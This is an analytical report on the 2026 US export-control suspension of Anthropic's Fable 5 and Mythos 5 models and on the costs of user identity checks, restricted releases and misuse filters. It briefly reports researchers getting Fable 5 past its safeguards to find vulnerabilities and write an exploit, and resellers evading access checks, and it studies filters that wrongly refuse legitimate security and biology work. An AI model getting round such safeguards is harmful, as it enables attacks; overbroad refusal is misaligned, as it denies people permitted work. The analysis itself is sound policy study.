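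The restriction on Anthropic's own staff was simple to apply, because an employer knows its workforce far better than a software company knows its subscribers. But complying was burdensome, because keeping foreign engineers away from the newest models removes people who might be needed to repair the safeguards that worried the government. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order could persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 under the June 26 letter, and the restriction on Fable 5 ended four days later, probably too soon for any such effect to show.

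### What Anthropic agreed to provide

By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests. It had made a series of promises as well:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them, so that they can run their own tests before a broad release.
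- Anthropic will assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators during those tests, and set up dedicated teams for shared research priorities.
- It will provide a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research.
- A new team will watch the main channels for reporting safeguard bypasses 24 hours a day.
- The company will tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and give them its threat reports before publication.

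Anthropic gave no budget for any of this, but the cost of the round-the-clock monitoring is the easiest to estimate. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $1 million at the $118 an hour the Commerce Department assumed for a manager in its 2024 cloud proposal. Anthropic probably pays more and may have more than one person on duty. Even one person on duty at all times takes more hours than the 5,000 a year the department expected all frontier developers combined to spend on its proposed reporting rule.

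The order accounts for only some of these costs. Anthropic said its commitments reflected existing work as well as new proposals, and it had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards without being ordered to.

It's also unclear how voluntary the promises were. No statute required them, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows that the June 26 letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" just before it relaxed the licence requirement. A company whose main product is offline has a weak bargaining position, so at least some of the new spending can reasonably be counted as a cost of getting the restriction lifted.

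### How much revenue did Anthropic lose?

Anthropic's securities filing can be used to estimate a rough ceiling. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), including $4.73 billion in the first quarter (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*). That leaves about $11.57 billion for April to June, which is consistent with the preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*).

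Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, from the evening of June 12 until some time on July 1. If the company had earned nothing at all in that time, the loss would have been:

$11.57 billion ÷ 91 days = about $127 million a day

$127 million × 19 days = about $2.4 billion

The quarterly average may understate June revenue, since revenue was growing fast and the suspension itself may have reduced the quarter's total. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion, which is about $178 million a day, or $3.4 billion over 19 days. Anthropic was probably earning less than that in June, so $3.4 billion is the safer upper limit.

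The true loss was probably far smaller, because both calculations assume that every customer stopped paying for everything. The order covered two models that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and customers who couldn't use Fable 5 could use those instead. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) notes that Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order didn't cover.

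Anthropic had included Fable 5 in several paid plans at no additional charge until June 22, so for the first ten days of the outage it was mostly failing to deliver something subscribers had already paid for. That could still cost it money if they cancelled. When the model returned, the company again included it in most plans, for up to half of a user's weekly limit, until July 7.

Most of the immediate loss would have come from customers who paid by use. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in 10% of Anthropic's revenue over those 19 days, a share chosen only for illustration, that would be $240 million on the $2.4 billion figure. FutureSearch puts their price at $50 per million output tokens (the units of text used to measure usage), against $25 for Opus. If all of those customers had bought the same quantity of Opus instead, Anthropic would have lost about $120 million, or 1% of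 the quarter's revenue. The lost profit would have been smaller, since the company could have used the spare computing capacity for other customers.

This calculation leaves out customers who switched to a rival and stayed there. Revenue kept growing after the suspension, which makes a mass departure unlikely, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without the order. FutureSearch forecast annual revenue of $93 billion for May 2027 both before the order and during the shutdown. It saw more risk for investors, and cut its low-end estimate of what the company would be worth three months after a share offering from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the controls ended, it raised that estimate to about $720 billion. These figures are one forecaster's judgements, not measured losses. The share offering went ahead in November, about four weeks before the forecast's central date.

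Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could occur again and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The report also quotes a warning of "material revenue losses", but Anthropic was referring to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon moved against it. The phrase is therefore not an estimate of what the June shutdown cost.

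### The government's case

The letter said officials saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, but it did not set out the evidence. Anthropic had said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. If officials believed someone could get past those safeguards, they had reason to worry about who was using Fable 5.

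Speed is the strongest part of the case for the suspension. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Loveless (2026) argues that the conservative course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. A mistaken suspension can be reversed in a few weeks, while a successful attack on a power grid or a bank may do lasting damage. A Commerce Department spokesman made a similar point when defending the two weeks it took to reach the partial settlement.

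The government may have had other worries. Semafor reported that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An order limited to the users behind the reported bypass would not have addressed that concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, elsewhere in the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global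 (2026).

Kessler also confirmed that the order did not go through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. This lets the government act quickly, but it gives fewer officials with technical or commercial knowledge a chance to ask whether a company can carry out the instruction. A short consultation might have revealed on June 12 that a rule about foreigners would shut out Americans, unless officials already knew that and accepted it.

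Anthropic's account somewhat weakens the government's case. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this is Anthropic's report of the researchers' view, and it does not show what they had told officials by June 12. The evaluation Kessler described is still not public, so outsiders have no good way to judge whether the danger justified the order.

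### The legal objections

Few of those who objected to the order deny that a government may block a dangerous model. Anthropic said it supported such a power if it came with a transparent and fair statutory process, but warned that the standard used for this order could halt new releases across the industry. The harder legal question is whether existing export law gave the Commerce Department the power it used.

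The letter relied on two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence user.

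Mayer Brown sees several problems with the order's legal basis. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not say which item the models were necessary for. Earlier controls had covered model weights, but this was apparently the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. A model's ability to produce dangerous information does not settle whether the model counts as technology under the Act.

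The objection about remote access is probably stronger. The Bureau's advice that remote use of software is not an export rests on opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and the Bureau had left all three on its website. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacked this authority. The bill doesn't prove that, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has, but together with the old opinions it gives a challenger a good argument.

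The order's breadth is also a problem. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, while the order applied to every foreign person, including a Canadian using Fable 5 to edit contracts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Officials could reply that an intelligence service can recruit a person of any nationality, but then excluding foreigners would not be enough, because the service could also recruit an American.

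Members of Congress from both parties questioned the Bureau's approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler responded to calls for more rules by saying that more regulation did not mean more national security. He also said companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. This suggests he expects that process to rely partly on the threat of another letter.

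Legion LegalTech, a US Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The department lifted the controls one week later, which removed the immediate need for an injunction and may have removed the court's reason to decide the case.

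## What does it take to establish who is using a model?

A developer can check a cooperative person's passport quite easily, and OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for some users. But a passport shows whether someone is eligible only if the rule is about nationality. Many people also reach a model through an employer or another company's product, so the developer never deals with them directly. Checks also turn away some legitimate users, and losing them can easily cost more than the checks.

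### Checking one person

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that some future models would be available only to organisations that had completed a check with a government-issued ID. Anthropic followed with checks on consumers. It published a privacy policy covering them on June 8, 2026, to take effect on July 8, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026). Anthropic published the policy four days before the Commerce Department's order, so it had planned these checks anyway and their basic cost belongs in the baseline.

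OpenAI and Anthropic describe verifying users in certain situations rather than checking everyone. OpenAI may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models. Anthropic may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks.

The developer first collects an identity document. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical, unexpired, government-issued photo ID, according to their help pages, *API Organization Verification* and *Identity verification on Claude*. Neither accepts photocopies, screenshots or digital driving licences. An eligible person therefore fails at this step if their licence exists only on a phone or their passport is at an embassy awaiting a visa.

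Software then tests whether the document is genuine. It can compare the layout with known examples, look for signs of editing, and recalculate the check digits in the printed lines at the bottom of a passport's photo page. Many passports also contain a chip with data digitally signed by the issuing country, which is much harder to forge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions mention only a camera, and a photograph is weaker evidence that the document is genuine than the chip's data would be.

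A genuine passport may belong to somebody else, so the developer may ask for a selfie. Software compares the face with the passport photo and tries to detect whether the camera is pointing at a live person.

The developer also has to record the result, so that it can hear an appeal or show a regulator what it did. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system but does not keep copies of the images.

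These checks identify the person who took them, but not whoever uses the account next month. Anthropic has prohibited consumers from sharing logins, API keys or accounts, but a prohibition alone does not reveal a change of user. The developer has to watch for signs such as a new device, country or payment card and decide when to ask for the document again. A low threshold means paying for more checks and annoying people who have only bought a new phone. Neither help page gives a schedule for repeat checks.

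Organisations go through a second check. OpenAI may ask for the legal name, address, tax or registration number and official business documents, and may compare them with public registers. It may also ask for proof that the person submitting them is authorised to do so. Anthropic asks for similar details and the representative's ID. Neither procedure identifies the organisation's other employees.

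Each person can verify only one account or organisation with OpenAI. This makes it harder to supply verified accounts to others, but it is awkward for consultants who legitimately manage several. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) shows that OpenAI limited the reuse of IDs from the start.

Verification often fails for mundane reasons. Anthropic mentions blurry photographs, expired documents and mistyped registration numbers, and says most users who fail succeed after taking a better picture or using a different ID. Its users get several attempts and can then write to the company. OpenAI does not override results manually or explain individual decisions, but it offers retries or appeals in some cases.

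That policy can leave an honest user stuck. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked the verification page. The developer then changed the account name to match a passport but could not try again, and support sent what looked like automated replies. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

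The damage from failing a check also depends on what the user loses. An organisation that fails OpenAI's check keeps the access it already had, so its existing software continues to work, but it can't use a new model or feature. Losing an entire account is much worse, particularly for someone who uses it for work.

### Location, residence, nationality and ownership

The four facts that access rules most often depend on need different evidence.

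| Fact | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location now | Network address | Where the person lives; whether the address is disguised |
| Residence | Residence permit, tax record or recent household bill | Citizenship; whether the person has since moved |
| Nationality | Passport or national identity card | Where the person lives and works; any second nationality |
| Company ownership | Company registers and shareholder records | Who the company's employees are; owners hidden behind other companies |

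OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a driving licence as proof of identity, but many places issue licences to foreign residents, so a rule about nationality would need another document. Even a passport may not be enough, because US rules based on nationality usually exempt permanent residents. A developer that checked only passports would wrongly exclude a French citizen with a green card.

Anthropic's rules combine several of these facts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the version that took effect on November 12, 2026 bars people from using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in regions the company doesn't support, such as Russia or China. It also bars organisations that are headquartered or legally registered in such a region, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there.

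A Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works there for a subsidiary of a Chinese company should be able to open a personal account, because New Zealand is a supported country and Anthropic's policy contains no nationality test. Her employer cannot have an account because it is Chinese-owned. The June order would have excluded her for being Russian, and it would also have excluded a colleague born in Auckland.

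Some Russian media outlets reported the November rules as a new ban, and Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) described them as a tightening that also covered cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November lists of supported countries and found them identical. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of its other changes that day the same way. Most of the cost of refusing Russian customers therefore dates from earlier rules, especially the September 2025 ownership restriction.

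Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which announced that restriction, also covered majority stakes held "indirectly", and tracing these accounts for much of the work of checking ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. The Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so a rule about control excludes the firm, even though multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company only a 36% economic interest.

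If a Chinese company owns a German customer, the developer needs records from both countries to trace the ownership, and from a third if the Chinese company has a parent elsewhere. The ownership can change when the German firm raises money or somebody buys it. Asking customers to certify their own ownership is much cheaper, but the developer then relies on their honesty.

Meduza reports that Anthropic's rules also cover employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even if the employees live elsewhere. To enforce this, Anthropic has to know who a person works for, which a passport doesn't show.

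Users have complained that Anthropic decides access by passport, regardless of where they live. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) quotes people who said they lost access immediately after uploading a Russian passport. They included a paying subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and others living in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its policy does not mention nationality.

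There are at least two plausible explanations. Anthropic may be using the passport as a rough guide to residence when it has no better evidence, which would fit the claim that the bans affected people without a residence permit outside Russia. Or it may have asked for ID only from accounts it already suspected, for example because someone had used them from Russia. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" on the account. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), an identity check can follow access from an unsupported region, and users with Chinese passports reported mixed results. These count against a simple ban by nationality, at least for Chinese citizens. But people whose check went smoothly seldom post about it, so the complaints can't show how often users pass or fail.

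OpenAI's customers have had similar doubts. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether a Russian ID made someone ineligible regardless of where they lived. A developer would get fewer of these questions and fewer appeals if it stated which fact its check is meant to establish.

### Employees, resellers and agents

A business customer usually has one contract with the developer, however many users it has. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require both the customer and its users to follow the policy on supported regions. Only the customer can see who those users are, because it hires them and issues their logins. If the customer certified its users' nationalities, the developer would need an audit to verify them.

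Identifying users is harder when they reach a model through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products built on it, so it legally covers nearly everyone. But only the cloud company's customer knows who its staff are, so a model developer that wants to exclude one of them has to send the instruction through both the cloud company and the customer.

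OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, require special approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. These services include model routers and AI gateways, which forward a customer's request to a model from one of several developers. An app that uses a model for its own features, such as a tax program that explains a form, does not need this approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that exempt apps still have to follow OpenAI's other usage rules.

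A router may send thousands of people's requests through one API key, so OpenAI sees a single caller. If one of those people misuses the model, OpenAI can block the key, but everyone else using it loses access too. A Chinese commentary, DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), explains that services can attach a "Safety ID" to help OpenAI tell end users apart without learning their names.

A separate identifier for each user helps stop abuse, because OpenAI can act against one person. It would not satisfy a nationality rule, since an anonymous user could be from anywhere. The router could check passports itself and send OpenAI a yes or no with each identifier. OpenAI would then not have to handle the documents, but a regulator would have to trust the router's checks.

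According to Huxiu's version of the same commentary, *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), approved services must keep safeguards equivalent to OpenAI's, investigate and act on suspected violations, and refuse users whom another service has banned. OpenAI moves much of the checking onto these intermediaries, so little of its cost would appear in OpenAI's own accounts.

The cost to an intermediary depends partly on whether it already identifies its customers. Huxiu describes b.ai, a reseller with more than two million users founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which lets people sign up with a blockchain login and pay anonymously. The article argues that b.ai must either change its service substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because it can hardly investigate or exclude people it cannot identify. A large router that already keeps customer records has much less to change, and might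 even gain business if smaller competitors cannot get approval.

Automated agents make it harder even to say who the user is. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps, often with nobody watching. A company might verify its identity, obtain a key, and set up an agent to answer customer emails. When a stranger writes to the company, the agent sends requests to the model. The developer sees the company's key and the company sees an email address, but neither has established who the stranger is. Anthropic's policy counts end users of products that include Claude as users, so a strict rule might require the company to identify the people who email it.

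*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares identifying a model's users with checking the companies that rent computers to train models. There are few of these companies, and they are large and run long jobs, so a cloud provider can investigate each one. Requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often generated by software, so a developer can't check identity documents for each request. It has to check the account holder once and then depend on them to control who, or what, uses the account's access key.

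### The cost of checking a million accounts

Neither company's help page gives a price per check or an error rate, so every input in the following example is invented except one official wage. The example shows how the costs relate to one another and is not an estimate for any particular developer.

Suppose a developer has one million accounts and a new rule bars 20% of the account holders. Everyone completes an eligibility check, which wrongly admits 1% of barred users and wrongly refuses 3% of eligible ones.

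| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 barred users | 2,000 | 198,000 |
| 800,000 eligible users | 776,000 | 24,000 |

Even at these error rates, about one in nine of the people refused was entitled to use the model. That share rises sharply when a rule bars fewer people. If only 1% of the million were barred, the same check would correctly refuse 9,900 people and wrongly refuse 29,700, so three out of four refusals would be mistakes.

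The developer can adjust its software to admit fewer barred users, but the software will then usually refuse more eligible ones. The developer might tolerate 2,000 barred users getting in when it is enforcing its own policy, but an export rule gives it good reason to refuse every doubtful case.

If 10% of eligible users give up when they see the request for ID, 80,000 people leave before the check begins. The check wrongly refuses 3% of the other 720,000, or 21,600 people, so the developer loses 101,600 eligible users in total. Assuming for simplicity that all 200,000 barred users still try, the developer runs 920,000 checks.

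- At $1 a check, the contractor charges $920,000.
- Staff look at 5% of the checks, for 10 minutes each. That is about 7,670 hours, or roughly $905,000 at the Commerce Department's $118 an hour for a manager. A real reviewer would probably earn less.
- If an average account would have brought $100 in profit over the year, losing 101,600 eligible users costs about $10.2 million.
- At the same profit, losing the 198,000 barred users whom the check correctly refuses costs $19.8 million.

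The checks and staff review cost about $1.8 million, which is 6% of the total and far less than the roughly $39 million it would cost to check a million people by hand. Software makes it cheap to check each person, but the developer still loses customers.

The profit per account matters most and is the least certain, because many accounts on a popular chat app are free and may earn nothing. If that profit is $18 a year, losing the eligible users would cost about as much as the checks and the review. Above that, the developer should worry more about how many legitimate users it loses than about what the contractor charges. Paying $2 a check instead of $1 might make sense if the better service kept even 10,000 more eligible users worth $100 each.

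Appeals can be expensive too. If all 21,600 wrongly refused users appealed and each case took half an hour, staff would spend 10,800 hours on them, at a cost of about $1.3 million at the same wage. Barred users may also appeal, and staff have to read each appeal to know whether it is justified. The developer can save money by not hearing appeals, but it would permanently lose customers it was allowed to keep.

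The 1% figure for wrong admissions is an average over everyone the rule bars. Most people give up when a check refuses them, but some barred users will conceal their location, use somebody else's account, or go to an intermediary that asks few questions. Huxiu reports that some unofficial resellers use pools of accounts to sell access at 5% to 30% of OpenAI's price, which suggests that people without technical skill can also get around the checks. The 2,000 who get in are therefore likely to include a disproportionate number of the most determined users, who may be the people the rule was written to stop.

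Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but their readiness assumes that the company serving the model cooperates and that the user has no more than medium capability. None was adequate when a state served the model. The ratings are mostly one researcher's, though a second rater gave the same rating for five of the seven methods they compared. The ratings support using identity checks against casual misuse much more than against an intelligence service.

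### Privacy

Verification also burdens users, who hand over a passport image and a scan of their face. If the scan is stolen, they can't replace their face as they could a password. People tell chatbots about their health, legal problems and work, and some would rather not attach a verified name to that record. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification* reports that some users worried about how long their data would be stored and whether it would be used for other purposes.

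In response to these objections, Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on the data or share it for marketing. Keeping the images with Persona also separates them from users' conversations, so someone who broke into one system would not automatically get both. But users have to trust two companies instead of one. Anthropic decides how long the data is kept, and its help page lists no retention period.

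The developer's own costs include the contractor's security reviews, staff to answer requests to see or delete data, and liability if someone steals the data. These costs grow with the number of documents it stores. A developer that checked a million new people a year and kept the images for five years would eventually hold images of five million people's documents.

Anthropic's age checks show how a provider can collect less personal data. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the verification company Yoti deletes a user's selfie and documents as soon as it has checked their age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. A nationality check could work the same way, with the contractor returning "eligible" or "not eligible" and deleting the passport image.

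Deleting identity documents after a check makes the decision harder to review, though. If a user appeals, nobody can look at the original document, so the user has to submit it again. If an official later asks why the developer admitted a particular person, the developer can show only that a contractor approved them. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. A government that wants companies to store fewer passports would need to say whether a dated record of the check's result is enough to comply. Until it does, a cautious developer has a legal reason to keep more personal data than the check needs.

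## What do restricted releases and misuse filters cost?

A developer that cannot identify most of its users can restrict its model for everyone and lift the restrictions for the few people it has vetted. Most customers then don't have to prove their identity. But the filters also block legitimate work, and they affect security engineers and biologists most because their ordinary questions resemble an attacker's. Anthropic has published how much it has reduced these wrongful blocks, but not how many remain.

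### One model, two versions

When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The user therefore usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer filters, so Anthropic pays for only one training run. The extra spending goes on filters, vetting and support for a second product.

Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier research. Red is probably more expensive for OpenAI because it has to develop and maintain those models separately.

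Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next pair of models, contains the most direct published measure of how much filters reduce performance. On a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, scored 55.8%, about 8% lower in relative terms but still well above Fable 5's 42.0%. A customer's loss depends on how closely their work resembles the test's tasks. A company that mostly drafts contracts may lose nothing, while one that tests networks for weaknesses may lose most of the capability it wanted.

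### Who gets the less restricted version

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners and announced about 150 more on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

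Choosing partners this carefully is slow. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. If it kept adding 150 partners every two months, it would take more than a century to reach 100,000. Anthropic has since opened a second route, the Cyber Verification Program. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams can now apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.1 and some Opus and Sonnet models.

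Daybreak admits more organisations. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A security company that wants to build the models into its own services submits a form. If OpenAI thinks the work is a good fit, it opens discussions, and its engineers then help the company build and test the service, including its safeguards.

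OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists the conditions for partners' access, which vary with the work: identity verification, agreed limits on what the partner may test, logging, monitoring and human oversight. A partner such as IBM or CrowdStrike uses the model on its customers' behalf and cannot pass on its access. OpenAI can therefore vet the partner instead of each customer, but the customers depend on the partner for any work that needs the model.

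OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, which is separate from the cost of vetting. Much of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own product, so the company will probably spend less than that, and some recipients may later become paying customers.

The biology programmes are at an earlier stage. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August, but did not say how many. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said other biology and chemistry researchers would have to keep using Opus-class models for now.

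None of these announcements gives a waiting time, an acceptance rate or a cost per applicant. The number of approved organisations is a poor measure of the burden without the number still waiting. The government, which has had a say in Anthropic's partner lists, may cause some of the wait.

### Where a filter draws the line

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that judges whether requests and answers are dangerous. The developer decides how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. No setting works perfectly, because an attacker and a defender can send identical requests, such as one to find the weak points in a program.

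Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. The margin catches dangerous requests that look milder than they are. It also limits the damage when somebody gets slightly past the filter, because the content they reach first is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

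A hypothetical example shows how many harmless requests a wide margin can block. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security-related requests are dangerous. A narrow setting blocks 90 of these and 1% of the harmless requests, or 999. A wider setting blocks 99 dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,995. The wider setting therefore stops nine more dangerous requests but blocks 3,996 more harmless ones, or 444 for each extra dangerous request stopped. That may be worthwhile if a single dangerous request could help an attacker shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

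Anthropic added a classifier in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that the bypass reached only into the safety margin. If so, the classifier interrupts users' routine coding and debugging more often for little extra protection. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its account is specific enough that other researchers with access to the Amazon report could check it.

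Developers can also improve a classifier instead of only moving its threshold. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites OR-Bench, a benchmark of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. It also cites FalseReject, a training dataset that reduced wrongful refusals without making models less safe. So a developer can use staff time to reduce the number of wrongful refusals users face. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to work on the model's safeguards, but it has not said how many people it moved or what work they left behind.

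The classifiers also use computing power. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes an arrangement on Claude Opus 5 that uses less, in which a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends only suspicious requests to a second check. As a hypothetical example, if the second check used 20% as much computing power as answering the request, and the probe flagged 5% of requests, the second check would add an average of 1% to the computing power used per request, compared with 20% if it ran on every request. Anthropic does not appear to have published the real figures.

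### What the published error figures leave out

Anthropic has reported four times how often Fable's filters intervene. The launch figure here comes secondhand from Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, and the August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

| When | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 launches with broad filters | Another model takes over in under 5% of sessions |
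| June 30, 2026 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, with no rate given |
| August 7, 2026 | Narrower biology filters | About 85% fewer switches to another model on biology |
| Launch of Fable 5.1 | Narrower cybersecurity filters | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code |

None of these figures measures the share of legitimate requests that the filters block. The 5% figure includes correct blocks, and it counts a session once even if the filter triggered 30 times. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or software exploits, so the filters could block a toxicologist far more often than the average user.

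Anthropic has not published the starting point for the 85% reduction, but it must have been high because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Most of the improvement went to clinicians and to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. When Anthropic later announced Fable 5.1, it applied the 85% figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

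The 60% reduction for cybersecurity comes from both better accuracy and a more lenient policy. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, which the company had deliberately blocked before. Requests to run penetration tests or write exploits still go to an Opus model.

The filters also deliberately block some legitimate users. Fable 5 still switches to Opus for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argues that dangerous and useful work overlap too much to separate, and cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom.

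Marshall and colleagues think a developer can filter much more selectively. Their benchmark has 542 questions, written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Ordinary users should get no answer to the 249 questions about catastrophic misuse. Another 149 are suitable for verified researchers, and the remaining 144 for anyone. If the dangerous fraction of biology is as tiny as they believe, a filter that blocks whole fields blocks far more useful work than it needs to. But someone still has to verify the researchers for the middle tier, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

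Anthropic says the alternative to broad biology filters was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. The filters thus let most customers use the model earlier, while biologists would have had to wait either way. By that comparison, the filters had little downside in the first two months. The comparison gets weaker with time, because a longer delay might have produced a version that biologists could use from the start.

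Misuse filters have also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. A customer comparing models before buying would have the same difficulty.

### Keeping customers' data

Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so developers have to store requests to detect it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even when customers used the model through another company's platform. Forrester notes that this overrode earlier agreements with customers to keep nothing. A law firm or hospital that had promised its clients confidentiality might have had to stay on an older model. Some independent testers withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have kept them.

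Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers and began introducing in autumn 2026. Customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. This restores privacy, but customers now have to run the storage and find people to read flagged conversations.

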